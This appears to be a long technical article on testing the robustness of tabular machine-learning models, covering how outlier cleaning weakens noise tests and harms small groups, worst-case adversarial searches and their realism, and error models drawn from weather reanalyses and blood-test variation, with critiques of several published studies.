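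Columns that are mostly zeros cause the worst failures. If 80% of applicants have no late payments, the median, the MAD and the interquartile range are all zero. Both the boxplot rule and the MAD rule then remove every applicant who has ever paid late, so a credit model trained on the remaining applicants can learn little about late payment.

### What removal does to the test

Removing 40, 40 and 50 from the ten values lowers their standard deviation from about 19 to 0.7. A test with a 10% budget then adds noise of 0.07 units instead of 1.9, which makes it about 27 times weaker, although the tester would still report a 10% budget. If a model changes its decision at 3.5, the original noise pushes a value of 3 over that threshold in about 40% of draws, and the new noise almost never does.

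The ten values are an extreme case, but ordinary skewed data behave similarly. In the lognormal column, the MAD rule removes fewer than a tenth of the rows but makes a 10% test about 2.6 times weaker. Replacing the extreme values instead of deleting their rows also weakens the test. When the median replaces the three high values among the ten, the standard deviation is still only 0.67.

H2O Model Validation's guide suggests cleaning or rescaling the data when a model does badly in the test. If a team does this and then reruns the test with noise based on the cleaned data, the score can improve just because the noise is smaller.

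Outlier removal also deletes the rows where a model is most likely to fail. After cleaning, no test row has a value above 3, and noise of 0.07 won't produce one. The model's predictions at 40 remain untested, and if the team cleaned the training data too, the model wasn't trained on such values either. The live system will still receive applicants with a value of 40. Removal is reasonable if it sends them to a person instead of scoring them, because the test then covers the cases the model will decide.

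### Which people the rules remove

Outlier rules flag rare values, and members of small groups are rare by definition. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) warns that these methods may flag members of minority groups much more often because "mainstream" behaviour tends to be the majority's. In an illustration from *FairOD* (2020), a minority group's outlier scores rose as the group became smaller relative to the majority.

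Suppose 95% of applicants are employees and 5% are self-employed, and both groups have an average income of $60,000. Incomes are Gaussian within each group, with a standard deviation of $5,000 for employees and $20,000 for the self-employed. The three-standard-deviation rule removes about 32% of the self-employed and fewer than one employee in 10,000. The MAD rule removes about 43% of the self-employed and 0.2% of employees. The noise in a later test will then mostly reflect how much employees' incomes vary. A small group with the same income distribution as everyone else would lose the same proportion of its members, so small size alone does not cause this disparity.

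Results from real data are less consistent. In *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making* (2024), Guha, Khan and colleagues compared outliers across sex, race and age groups in five datasets on income, credit and heart disease. Which group had more outliers depended on the dataset and the outlier rule, and they did not find enough evidence that outliers are associated with group membership. They caution that they had no verified clean data, so the rules might also be missing errors that mainly affect disadvantaged groups.

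They then trained and evaluated 26,400 models to measure how cleaning affected predictions. They found outliers with the three-standard-deviation rule, the boxplot rule and an isolation forest, which isolates unusual rows by splitting the data at random and was set to flag 1% of rows. They replaced outlying values with the column's mean, median or mode, and compared each model with one trained and tested on the original data.

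Cleaning made accuracy worse in nearly half of the cases. One fairness measure, equal opportunity, compares how often the model approves the people in each group who deserve approval. When groups were defined by a single attribute, cleaning widened this gap in 48.7% of cases and narrowed it in 3.7%. Results on other measures were better. For groups defined by two attributes, such as race and sex, cleaning made approvals more equally reliable across groups in 21.3% of cases and less equally reliable in 16.7%.

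This is good evidence that automatic outlier cleaning can harm some groups even when it doesn't consistently single them out. Guha and colleagues kept every row and changed its values, so they didn't measure the effect of deleting rows. They also cleaned the test data in the same way as the training data, so the results don't show how models trained on cleaned data would treat people whose unusual values are left unchanged.

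Deleting incomplete rows is a related practice, and the pattern across groups is clearer. Guha and colleagues found more missing values in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons by a single attribute. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) points out that discarding such rows can bias the sample. In the Adult census dataset, for example, about 6% of rows lack both the type of employer and the occupation, which suggests that the gaps are not random.

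### The case for cleaning

The argument for cleaning data is that recording errors happen and can ruin a test based on spread. If someone typed 500 instead of 50 in the ten-value column and nobody removed it, that one error would largely determine the size of the perturbations.

There is also some evidence that cleaning improves models. In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) studied 14 real datasets with real errors, using the same three ways of finding outliers. Outlier cleaning improved performance in 31% of 560 comparisons, reduced it in 8% and made no significant difference in 61%. Gains were most common on the EEG and Sensor datasets, and most of the losses came from a credit dataset. This would make sense if extreme values are more often errors in instrument readings than in financial data, though Li and colleagues say they don't know whether the outliers in their data were true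 ones.

These numbers may be unreliable, because Guha and colleagues found a bug in the *CleanML* software, which they were building on, that sometimes shuffled the results between cleaning methods. They fixed the bug and ran their own study twice, with identical results. Their less favourable findings therefore deserve more weight, at least for data about people.

Extremeness is a poor way to find errors, even if errors are common. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give a made-up sample of 20 measurements, nearly all between 7.3 and 8, with one at 17.64. An investigation finds that a wrong instrument setting spoiled that measurement and three others that look ordinary, so deleting only the extreme value would leave three errors in the data. They also consider good values from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, mixed with bad values whose standard deviation is 5. A cut-off at 3 catches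 only about 55% of the bad values.

They advise analysts to record every outlier and look for its cause. Analysts should correct or drop values that are clearly errors, but keep outliers whose cause is unclear, even if those values look wrong. For borderline cases, they suggest running the analysis both with and without the outliers.

### Keeping the scale independent of the cleaning

One remedy is to set the amount of noise in the feature's original unit, based on information from outside the dataset. If a clerk might miscount by one, the noise on the ten values should be about one unit, whether or not the 40s and the 50 are in the data. Medical tests often come with a reference range, the interval in which most healthy people's results fall. For potassium in the blood this is roughly 3.5 to 5.0 millimoles per litre, so a noise budget of 10% could mean 10% of that range's width, or 0.15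 millimoles per litre. Robustness tests on data from a kidney ward and a routine screening clinic would then use the same amount of noise, although potassium varies much more among the ward's patients.

This takes more work because someone has to choose a scale for each column. A reference range is also only a convention for the size of a change. It describes how much healthy people differ, which may have little to do with how large measurement errors are likely to be.

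Another remedy is to remove only impossible values, such as a negative age or a percentage above 100. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) describes this as part of traditional data cleaning, which holds values within set ranges or checks them against outside sources. The California Department of Water Resources' *Outlier Detection Test Best Practices* (2026) also includes a check for off-scale readings. Its stated aim is to miss as few wrong readings and mark as few correct ones as possible. A limit based on the subject matter does not tighten when most rows are alike. But it won't catch an income of $40,000 entered as $400,000, so a person still has to look at unusual but possible values.

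A team that can't settle on one way to prepare the data can report the test under several, preferably varying one thing at a time. Changing the divisor while keeping the model and test rows fixed shows how much the result depends on the size of the noise. Cleaning the training data in different ways while keeping the noise fixed in original units shows how much the model changes. Both tests should include the extreme rows unless they are known errors, even if the team leaves them out when calculating the divisor.

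Trying several cleaning methods can also reveal a better one. Guha and colleagues looked at 60 combinations of dataset, group, fairness measure and type of error. In 53 of them, at least one cleaning method did not make fairness worse, and in 17 at least one improved both fairness and accuracy. But a team that tries ten versions and reports only the best hides the uncertainty that the comparison was meant to show. If one model looks more stable than another only after the MAD rule has removed a tenth of the applicants, the team should disclose that in its report.

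## Searching for the worst case within a distance limit

Security researchers often test robustness without a noise distribution. They define a set of permitted changes to a row and check whether any of them alters the prediction. Someone trying to get a fraudulent payment past a model doesn't choose changes at random, so a change that would appear once in a million random draws still matters if they can find it.

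In symbols, the prediction $f(x)$ for a row $x$ is robust if

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,$$

where $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is the budget. A tester can also turn the question round and look for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The resulting row is the nearest counterexample, and its distance from the original row serves as a robustness score.

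### Three distance limits

Testers usually measure the size of a change by the largest change to any single feature ($\ell_\infty$), the Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$), or the number of features that change ($\ell_0$). The table compares two changes to a row with four standardised features.

| Change | Largest single change | Euclidean distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in all four features | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
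| 0.2 in one feature | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

A limit on the largest change to any feature suits errors that affect every feature a little, such as rounding. It lets all the features change at once, so with 100 features and a limit of 0.1, the Euclidean distance can reach 1. A limit on the number of changed features suits a form with one wrong entry, but it doesn't limit the size of the error, so an income of $30,000 could become $3 million.

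Categories fit badly into any of these distance measures. Most models take a category as a set of columns, one for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Swapping one category for another changes two columns by 1, which is a Euclidean distance of 1.41. If the numerical features run from 0 to 1, going from the lowest income in the data to the highest is a distance of only 1. A Euclidean limit therefore either rules out most category changes or allows very large numerical ones, as He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*.

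### What a guarantee covers

For some models, a tester can prove that no change within the distance limit flips the prediction. Such a proof covers one row, one model and one set of allowed changes. For those changes, it is stronger than any sampling test because it shows that the flip probability is zero under every noise distribution that stays within the set. It doesn't show that the prediction is correct.

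The proof also gives little information about noise that can move the input outside the set. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and independent across features, and the nearest counterexample is three noise standard deviations away. The flip probability is then at most the chance that the noise moves the input that far. This chance is 1.1% with two features but 53% with ten, because small changes in many features add up to a long distance.

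Most testers search for a counterexample instead of constructing a proof. Finding one shows that the model can be fooled within the limit, but finding none may only mean that the search was poor. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of such searches on tabular data, reports a clear example. On a physics dataset, one search fooled a model on every row at a moderate limit but on only about 40% of rows at the widest. The true worst case cannot become milder as the limit widens, because a wider limit allows every change that the narrower one did. The drop disappeared when the search took smaller and more numerous steps.

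### How the feature distribution comes back in

A worst-case test needs no noise distribution, but it still depends on assumptions about the features. The scaling of the data determines how large the limit is in original units such as dollars or years, and papers aren't always clear about which scaling they use. He, Stevens and colleagues describe a limit of 0.5 as half of each feature's range, but they also report standardising the features, which would make it half a standard deviation. For PiML's column of ten values, the limit would be 24.5 units under the first interpretation and 9.5 under the second.

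The usual limits also treat all directions of change alike. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a credit-card application that records age and number of dependents, which are correlated. A Euclidean limit allows an applicant to become younger and gain dependents as readily as to become older and gain them. This makes sense for a fraudster who can type anything into the form, but as a description of ordinary variation it amounts to assuming that the features are unrelated.

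Missing values bring in the dependence structure even when the model comes with a guarantee. Suppose a model's score can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, studied explanations that hide some features and average the score over the values those features are likely to take, given the rest. The limit on the averaged score rises to

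$$L+2BM,$$

where $B$ is the largest size the score can have and $M$ bounds how quickly the distribution of the hidden features changes with the visible ones. If the features are independent, $M$ is zero. For two standardised Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.9, their formula gives an $M$ of about 1.5, so a score between 0 and 1 has a limit of $L+3.1$. A lender that fills gaps in its applications this way would face the same extra term.

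### Why the distance is not a probability

Scher and Trügler argue, for two reasons, that the distance to the nearest counterexample does not measure how likely a prediction is to change by accident.

One problem is that the distance ignores the shape of the decision boundary, the line or surface where the predicted class changes. Their example is a rule whose boundary has a corner. In lending terms, suppose a bank approves an applicant only if income and credit score each exceed a threshold. If we measure both features in standard deviations of their noise, and the noise is Gaussian and independent, the three applicants below are all at distance 1 from their nearest counterexample.

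| Applicant | Distance | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, 1 above one threshold and far above the other | 1 | 15.9% |
| Approved, 1 above both thresholds | 1 | 29.2% |
| Refused, 0.71 below both thresholds | 1 | 5.7% |

The second applicant can lose approval in two ways, while the third loses it only if both features rise together. The distance doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only the shortest route across the boundary.

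The other reason is that the orientation of the errors matters, even when the boundary is straight. In the earlier linear example, the distance to the boundary was always 0.71, but the flip probability ranged from 0.08% to 14.6% depending on the correlation of the noise.

As an obvious fix, Scher and Trügler consider scoring each row by how probable its nearest counterexample is under the noise. This accounts for the orientation of the errors, but it still uses only one point. The first two applicants in the table would get the same score, although one is nearly twice as likely to flip. The method can also give different scores to equally robust rows. A row midway between two thresholds, 1.5 standard deviations from each, flips in 13.4% of draws. So does a row 1.11 standard deviations from a single threshold, although its nearest counterexample is much more probable.

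Changing the distance measure has the same weakness unless the classifier is linear. In the linear case, if $S$ is the covariance matrix of the noise and we measure a change $\delta$ by $\sqrt{\delta^{\top}S^{-1}\delta}$, the distance to the boundary is the quantity that determines the flip probability in the earlier linear formula. But a curved boundary lies at different distances in different directions, and reweighting can't remove those differences. On two small real datasets, Iris and Ionosphere, Scher and Trügler found that distance and flip probability gave partly different rankings of the rows.

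None of this counts against the distance as a measure of what an attacker could do. An attacker needs only one route.

### Learning plausible changes from the data

Researchers who want more realistic counterexamples often adjust the limit to fit the data. Erdemir and colleagues replace $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$ with $\|\Omega\delta\|\le\epsilon$, where $\Omega$ is a matrix that makes some changes cost more than others. Their main choice leads to the Mahalanobis distance,

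$$\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data. Take two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03, while raising one and lowering the other by 1 has a distance of 4.47. The Euclidean distance is 1.41 for both.

The $\Sigma$ here describes how people differ, whereas the $S$ in the linear formula describes how errors vary. The two can be quite different, as in the earlier example of height and weight.

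Erdemir and colleagues also define plausibility directly, as a minimum probability density that the changed row must have. They prove that a smaller Mahalanobis limit gives more plausible rows, but only for Gaussian data. Even then, a row that starts at the edge of the data can end up well outside it, because the limit restricts only how far the row moves.

They used these limits to train neural networks to resist attacks, then tested the networks with other researchers' attacks on malware, credit and spam data. Every adjusted limit gave better protection than a plain Euclidean limit with the same average size of change. This is good evidence that the adjustment helps in training, but it is less clear that a tester can use the data to choose the right adjustment. One of their variants allows larger changes to features that correlate more strongly with the outcome. LowProFool, an attack that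 the TabAttackBench paper describes, uses the same correlations in reverse, on the theory that people are less likely to notice changes to unimportant features. If one feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and another 0.1, the first may move five times as far as the second under their variant, but only a fifth as far under LowProFool.

### Searching inside a generative model

A covariance matrix captures only linear relationships between features. He, Stevens and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row into a short code and rebuilds the row from it. They search for small changes to the code that make the model give a wrong prediction for the rebuilt row. The network has learned to produce rows like those in its training data, so the rebuilt rows should preserve the relationships between features. Researchers call changes that preserve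 these relationships "on-manifold".

They used six datasets and three models to compare this with searches that change the features directly. The table gives their results for a standard neural network. "Success" is the share of test rows that the network gets wrong after the change. The last column is success discounted by the share of changed rows that an outlier test flags.

| Dataset | Search | Success | Flagged as outliers | Success after discount |
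|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Direct | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Adult (income) | Code | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| Phishing | Direct | 96.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Phishing | Code | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| Electricity | Direct | 62.6% | 0% | 62.6% |
| Electricity | Code | 80.2% | 3.0% | 77.8% |
| German credit | Direct | 89.5% | 21.3% | 70.4% |
| German credit | Code | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

Every row that the direct search produced on the phishing data was an outlier. However, the comparison favours the code search, because the autoencoder that builds its rows also supplies the scale used in the outlier test. The test may also be too lenient. A standard test compares the squared Mahalanobis distance with a cut-off, but the published formula compares the unsquared distance with the same cut-off. For the 16-number codes used on Adult, the formula therefore allows distances up to 26.3 instead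 of 5.1. If the experiments followed the formula, they passed many rows that a standard test would flag.

The code search can miss counterexamples, as it did on the German credit data. That dataset has only 1,000 rows, and the autoencoder rebuilt just 74% of the categories correctly. The direct search found far more counterexamples that passed the same outlier test. A tester who ran only the code search would have wrongly concluded that the network was very robust.

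The choice of generator also matters. A generative adversarial network, another common type, rebuilt only 12% of Adult's categories correctly, compared with 99% for the autoencoder. A small change to the code usually alters several features at once, on average 4.7 of Adult's 12. The team tried three ways to reduce this number, with almost no success, so the method is poorly suited to testing a single wrong entry.

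Learned plausibility also requires human judgement. Studies that use generative adversarial networks generally aim to change only non-functional features, according to the literature review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), so someone has to decide which features are non-functional.

### Rare inputs that are real

All of these methods judge plausibility by past data, so they tend to exclude inputs that are rare but real. In the earlier example, a small self-employed group has the same average income as employees, but its incomes vary four times as much. A Gaussian model fitted to everyone has a standard deviation of about $6,600. If a tester treats only the central 95% of that model as plausible, about 1% of employees and 52% of the self-employed fall outside it, and the test would never produce their incomes.

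Relationships between features can also change. A covariance matrix fitted to years when inflation and unemployment moved in opposite directions would make a joint rise look implausible, but both rose in the 1970s. A stress test that excludes years like those is not very useful.

Recording errors are a more basic problem. A plausibility limit would exclude a height entered in inches instead of centimetres, because that value is implausible under any model of the data, but the prediction may fail for the same reason.

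As with outlier removal, the limit makes most sense when the live system filters out odd-looking rows before the model scores them. An attacker then has to stay within the range the filter accepts, so the tester can reasonably search within that range too, using the live filter instead of a separate model of plausibility.

### The trade-off between success and realism

TabAttackBench measures how much different searches reduce realism. It uses 11 datasets, three of which mix numbers and categories, and four models: logistic regression, a standard neural network and two transformers. It scales numerical features to between 0 and 1 and runs five searches, with Gaussian noise as a baseline. Three of the searches limit the largest change to any single feature. The other two, C&W and DeepFool, look for a small Euclidean change.

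They judged how noticeable the changes were by four measures:

- Proximity is the Euclidean distance between the changed row and the original.
- Sparsity is the share of features that change.
- Deviation is the share of changed rows that count as outliers by Mahalanobis distance.
- Sensitivity adds up the changes after dividing each by its feature's standard deviation, so changes to features with little spread count for more.

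The searches that limit the largest change fooled the models most reliably but produced far more outliers. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Dataset | Outliers, largest-change searches | Outliers, C&W | Outliers, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | About 100% | 14–34% | 20–46% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100% | 6–9% | 22–51% |
| Electricity | 60–88% | 2–9% | 12–39% |

On a breast-cancer dataset, even C&W and DeepFool produced outliers in 67 to 93% of cases. On Adult and COMPAS, four of the five searches changed at most 1% of the categorical columns when attacking the neural networks and transformers, so those tests in effect covered only the numerical features.

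Part of this trade-off comes from the set-up. The team chose each search's budget at the point where its success rate levelled off, which for the largest-change searches was usually 0.3. Moving every feature by up to 30% of its range will produce outliers, and a smaller budget would have produced fewer. The budgets also seem to have varied. On a dataset with five features, a limit of 0.3 allows a Euclidean distance of at most 0.67, but the paper reports distances of up to 1.27 for these searches.

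*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between two searches that need only the model's predictions. One found about four times as many counterexamples as the other, but its counterexamples were farther from the original rows.

To rank the searches, TabAttackBench combined the four measures into one score and compared it with the success rate. DeepFool did best, and most of its results were both more successful and less noticeable than Gaussian noise. C&W's changes were hard to notice but often failed. The other three searches succeeded, but their changes were easy to notice.

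The combined score is questionable, though. The team chose a harmonic mean so that a poor result on any one measure would show, but a harmonic mean is pulled towards its lowest values, and on these measures low values are good. The harmonic mean of 0.01, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.04, so one excellent result hides three poor ones. The separate outlier rates are a better guide, and by those C&W was more realistic than DeepFool on all three mixed datasets.

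## Modelling the errors that are known to occur

Most wrong inputs have ordinary causes rather than malicious ones. A thermometer drifts, a clerk types an extra zero, or a patient's blood count changes from one day to the next. An error model lets a tester perturb each feature the way these causes do, regardless of how widely the feature varies in the data.

### A separate distribution for every row

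Scher and Trügler give each test row $x$ its own error distribution $\hat p_x$, because the size of an error can depend on the value. The tester can write the distribution as a formula or as a program that generates examples. The flip probability is then

$$P=\int L(x,x')\,\hat p_x(x')\,dx',$$

where $x'$ is the error and $L$ is 1 if adding it changes the predicted class and 0 otherwise. As before, the tester estimates it from the fraction of sampled errors that change the class. A model that predicts a number needs a threshold too, and a draw counts as a change if it moves the prediction by more than that.

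Scher and Trügler's printed formula also divides by $\int L\,dx'$, the size of the region where the class changes. This is a mistake, since the integral above is already a probability. For a linear classifier the region is infinitely large, so the printed formula would give every row a flip probability of zero. The sampled fraction doesn't have this problem, so it is the figure to use.

For categories, they suggest a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that each category turns into each of the others. It can make fog turn into rain more often than into sunshine, without using the outcome to decide which categories are close. They describe the matrix as symmetric, but real mistakes often aren't. Suppose 95% of applicants are employees and 5% are self-employed, and 2% of each group are recorded as the other. The recorded share of self-employed applicants then rises from 5% to 6.8%,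 because there are so many more employees to misrecord. If the form shows "employee" by default and some clerks forget to change it, nearly all the mistakes turn self-employed applicants into employees, so the matrix should make that change more likely than the reverse.

Typing mistakes are easier to write as a program. To simulate heights entered in inches instead of centimetres, the program could leave the height unchanged in 99 draws out of 100 and divide it by 2.54 in the remaining one. The flip probability from this mistake can't exceed 1%, however badly the model handles it. It is more informative to report how often the mistake happens and, separately, how many predictions flip when it does.

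### Many features

The standard error of a sampled fraction is $\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}$ for $N$ draws, whatever the number of features. Scher and Trügler therefore seem too pessimistic when they warn that sampling is bound to fail with many features because the space around a row becomes too large to explore.

An experiment by Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, supports this. They trained nine decision trees on shrunken images of handwritten digits, with 9 to 100 features, and drew a million errors for each row to estimate flip probabilities. The sampled probabilities differed from the exact ones only from the third decimal place on, even with 100 features.

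Their exact method works because a tree only compares features with thresholds, which cut the feature space into boxes where every row gets the same class. The probability that a row keeps its class is the total probability of landing in boxes of that class. Suppose a tree approves applicants with an income above $30,000 and debts below $10,000. An applicant has a recorded income of $33,000 and debts of $9,000, with independent Gaussian errors whose standard deviations are $2,000 and $1,000. She keeps her approval with probability 0.933 × 0.841 = 0.785, so her flip probability is 21.5%.

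Twenty features with nine thresholds each make $10^{20}$ boxes, so Schweimer and Scher skip those that lie wholly outside the region holding 99% of the error. This changes the result by at most one percentage point. For a small random forest with 25 features, it cut the time per row from 3–15 minutes to 1–99 seconds.

The method also works for many non-Gaussian errors. When some features had errors with a lower limit, several rows had a flip probability of exactly zero, because an error that can only raise a value never pushes it below a threshold. Incomes that applicants round up have errors of this kind. With symmetric noise, half the draws would be understatements, which hardly anyone makes.

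Specifying the errors does get harder with more features. Ten features have 45 correlations between their errors, and a hundred have 4,950. Scher and Trügler suggest perturbing only along the few directions in which the data vary most. They concede that this can't work in general, since independent noise in each sensor barely shows up in those directions.

### Visibility at Graz airport

The most realistic example in Scher and Trügler's paper is a small neural network that predicts fog at the airport of Graz, Austria. Its inputs are ten weather variables from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a 25-kilometre grid. Fog here means visibility below 10 kilometres, a much looser criterion than the 1 kilometre that meteorologists usually require. The hourly data cover 2022. Of every four weeks, two were used for training, one for validation and one for testing, so that most neighbouring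 hours with nearly identical weather fell in the same set.

ERA5 provides a best guess and, to estimate its error, ten alternative reconstructions of all the variables. The spread among the ten indicates how uncertain each variable is and which variables have correlated errors. Scher and Trügler trained the network on the best guess, then used the alternatives to calculate a separate error covariance matrix for each test hour.

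For many hours the flip probability was close to zero, and for no hour was it above one half. They point out that the distance to the nearest counterexample could not have shown this. However, finding no hour above one half is less informative than it sounds, because by the linear formula, Gaussian noise centred on a row can never flip a linear classifier more than half the time, and a smooth network is nearly linear over short distances. The flip probability can exceed one half only if the boundary bends around the row. For example, an applicant who only just clears two separate thresholds loses approval in up to three draws out of four.

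Ten alternatives are also very few for ten variables. Even when two errors are unrelated, ten Gaussian draws will show a correlation beyond ±0.63 one time in twenty. In the earlier linear example with two features, unrelated errors gave a flip probability of 7.9%. A tester who estimated the correlation at −0.63 would report 1.0%, and one who estimated it at +0.63 would report 13.4%.

The test also leaves at least one combination of the ten variables unchanged, because ten alternatives can differ from their average in at most nine independent directions. If the network is sensitive to that combination, the test misses it. Pooling the correlations over many hours of similar weather, while keeping the size of the errors specific to each hour, would probably help with both problems.

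### Variation in blood tests

Laboratory medicine has unusually good data on error. Biological variation is how much a person's true value moves around their own average over time. Analytical variation comes from the measurement itself, including differences between repeated measurements of the same sample. Laboratories express both as coefficients of variation, which are standard deviations divided by the mean. The coefficients combine as

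$$CV_T=\sqrt{CV_A^2+CV_I^2},$$

where $CV_A$ is the analytical coefficient and $CV_I$ the biological one. Fasting, exercise and the handling of the sample add further variation, which careful laboratory practice can keep small.

*Everything is Varied* (Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues, 2022) used such coefficients to test models that diagnose COVID-19 from routine blood tests. Its coefficients show how much measured variation differs from noise scaled to the spread of the data. The table applies these coefficients to a patient without COVID-19 with average values.

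| Blood test | Standard deviation across patients | Noise at a 5% budget | Measured variation | Measured variation as a share of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-glutamyl transferase (U/L) | 140.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5% |
| Creatine kinase (U/L) | 382 | 19 | 28 | 7% |
| White cells (billion per litre) | 4.77 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 20% |
| Calcium (mmol/L) | 0.17 | 0.009 | 0.077 | 45% |
| Neutrophils (% of white cells) | 13.4 | 0.67 | 10.8 | 81% |

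No single budget would fit all five tests, since 5% is about right for the first enzyme but 16 times too small for neutrophils. The figures for the two enzymes are probably so low because a few very ill patients have extremely high values, which inflate the standard deviation.

### The COVID-19 experiment

The data came from 1,422 patients who went to hospital in Milan between February and May 2020, of whom 53% had COVID-19. Campagner and colleagues trained seven common types of model: logistic regression, a support vector machine, nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, random forests, gradient boosting and extremely randomised trees. They used 3-fold cross-validation, which tests on each third of the patients after training on the other two thirds, and repeated it 100 times. Each time, they tested the models on the original rows and on copies with simulated biological and analytical variation.

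They measured performance mainly by accuracy and by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The best AUC fell from 0.87 on the original rows to 0.69 on the perturbed rows, and the best accuracy fell from 0.80 to about 0.5. All seven models did significantly worse on the perturbed rows.

They then tried to make the models more robust. One approach replaced each training patient with 100 noisy copies. Another represented each patient by a distribution of possible values, using algorithms designed for such data. The best model of each kind reached an AUC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.79 on perturbed rows, almost as good as the ordinary models on the original rows.

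If these numbers are right, ordinary day-to-day variation in blood is enough to ruin a diagnostic model that looks good in testing. There are several reasons to doubt them.

The published covariance matrix for the noise has the standard deviation, $x\,CV_T$, on its diagonal instead of the variance, $(x\,CV_T)^2$. If the code used the formula as printed, the noise was too large for features with small values and too small for features with large ones. Calcium would get noise with a standard deviation of 0.28 instead of 0.077, which is more than the spread of calcium across patients. Lactate dehydrogenase, which averages 333, would get 4.5 instead of 20.

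The coefficients look doubtful too. For patients with COVID-19, the biological coefficient for aspartate transaminase, a liver enzyme, is 0.52. The other 17 lie between 0.010 and 0.098, so 0.052 seems more likely. 16 of the 18 coefficients are also lower for patients with COVID-19 than for healthy people. It would be odd if blood values varied less in people ill enough to be in hospital than in healthy volunteers.

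The journal version, *Everything is Varied* (Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues, 2023), doesn't settle these questions. Its manuscript reports the same results, formula and 0.52. Its worked example uses numbers that make sense only as standard deviations, which suggests the team understood the quantity correctly, but the code could still have treated them as variances. Both versions have a placeholder where the link to the code should be.

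The results are strange. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than calling every patient positive, which would be right 53% of the time. Yet the noise can't have destroyed the information in the blood tests, because models trained on noisy copies recovered nearly all of it. Perhaps excessive noise obscured a few features that the ordinary models relied on, such as calcium, and the retrained models learned to use others. This is a guess, but anyone with the code could check it quickly.

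### What the realism check could not detect

Campagner and colleagues wanted the noise to leave the distribution of the data roughly unchanged. They compared the original and perturbed distributions of four features (lymphocytes, white cells, neutrophils and aspartate transaminase) with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. None of the four features differed significantly.

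The test checks each feature separately, so it doesn't measure how features vary together. If each column were shuffled at random among the patients, the data would pass perfectly even though every row would be meaningless. The test also omits 14 of the 18 blood tests, including calcium.

Dependence between features matters a great deal here because five of them are percentages of white cells: neutrophils, lymphocytes, monocytes, eosinophils and basophils. In a real blood count they add up to about 100. Campagner and colleagues drew the noise for each feature independently. For an average patient without COVID-19, the total of the five would then have a standard deviation of 11 and differ from 100 by more than ten points in over a third of draws. Even under the literal reading of the formula, the standard deviation would be almost 4. Real counts used for training contain no such rows, which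 may explain part of the model's failure. The team acknowledge that independence is a strong assumption, though a common one in research on biological variation, and recommend work on models that allow for dependence.

Gaussian noise adds impossible values, which here can reveal the diagnosis. The coefficients for neutrophils are much larger for patients without COVID-19. If two patients both have 90% neutrophils, noise of the intended size raises the value above 100% in about 23% of draws for the patient without COVID-19 and about 0.04% for the patient with it. A model trained on noisy copies could learn that an impossible value means no COVID-19, which would help it on the perturbed test rows but not in a hospital. The algorithms that represent patients as distributions may have a more direct advantage, because the printed procedure uses the true diagnosis to set the width of each test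 patient's distribution.

### Adding error to data that already contain it

Even if the noise had the right size and correlations, the fall in AUC from 0.87 to 0.69 would not show what happens in use. Every patient's recorded blood count already contains one draw of biological and analytical variation, and the perturbation adds a second. The AUC of 0.87 therefore already includes the effect of normal variation. If the hospital took a second sample from the same patients and their illness had not changed, each new sample would also contain one draw, so as a group the samples would look like the first ones. The AUC should again be about 0.87, although some individual patients would change class.

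The same problem affects flip probabilities for single rows. Suppose true incomes are Gaussian with a mean of $60,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, and recording errors have a standard deviation of $10,000. A lender approves a large loan for anyone with an income above $90,000, and one applicant's recorded income is $100,000. The table compares three ways to calculate how doubtful her approval is.

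| Question | Centre of the distribution | Standard deviation | Chance of falling below $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if we add a new error to the recorded income? | $100,000 | $10,000 | 16% |
| What if we knew her true income? | $92,000 | $8,900 | 41% |
| What if we recorded her income again? | $92,000 | $13,400 | 44% |

The centre moves because high incomes are rare, so a record of $100,000 is more likely to be a lower income with a positive error than a higher income with a negative one. For Gaussian data, the expected true value is $\mu+r(x-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $r$ (0.8 here) is the share of the recorded variance that comes from real differences between people. Around that centre, the true value has variance $r\sigma_e^2$ and a second record has variance $(1+r)\sigma_e^2$, where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the error.

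An insurer defending a rejection needs the answer to the second question, and a doctor deciding whether to repeat a blood test needs the answer to the third. Most perturbation tests answer the first, and that answer is right only if the recorded value is exactly true. Answering either of the others requires the distribution of true incomes, so even with a perfect error model, the tester still has to make assumptions about how the feature is distributed. When the error is small compared with the spread of the data, the correction to the centre is small too. With an error of $2,000, the correction for this applicant would be only about $400.

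### Where error models come from

Repeat measurements are the most direct source of data on feature errors. To separate analytical from biological variation in blood, a laboratory takes samples from the same people at several times and measures each sample at least twice. Differences between measurements of the same sample are analytical, and the remaining variation is biological.

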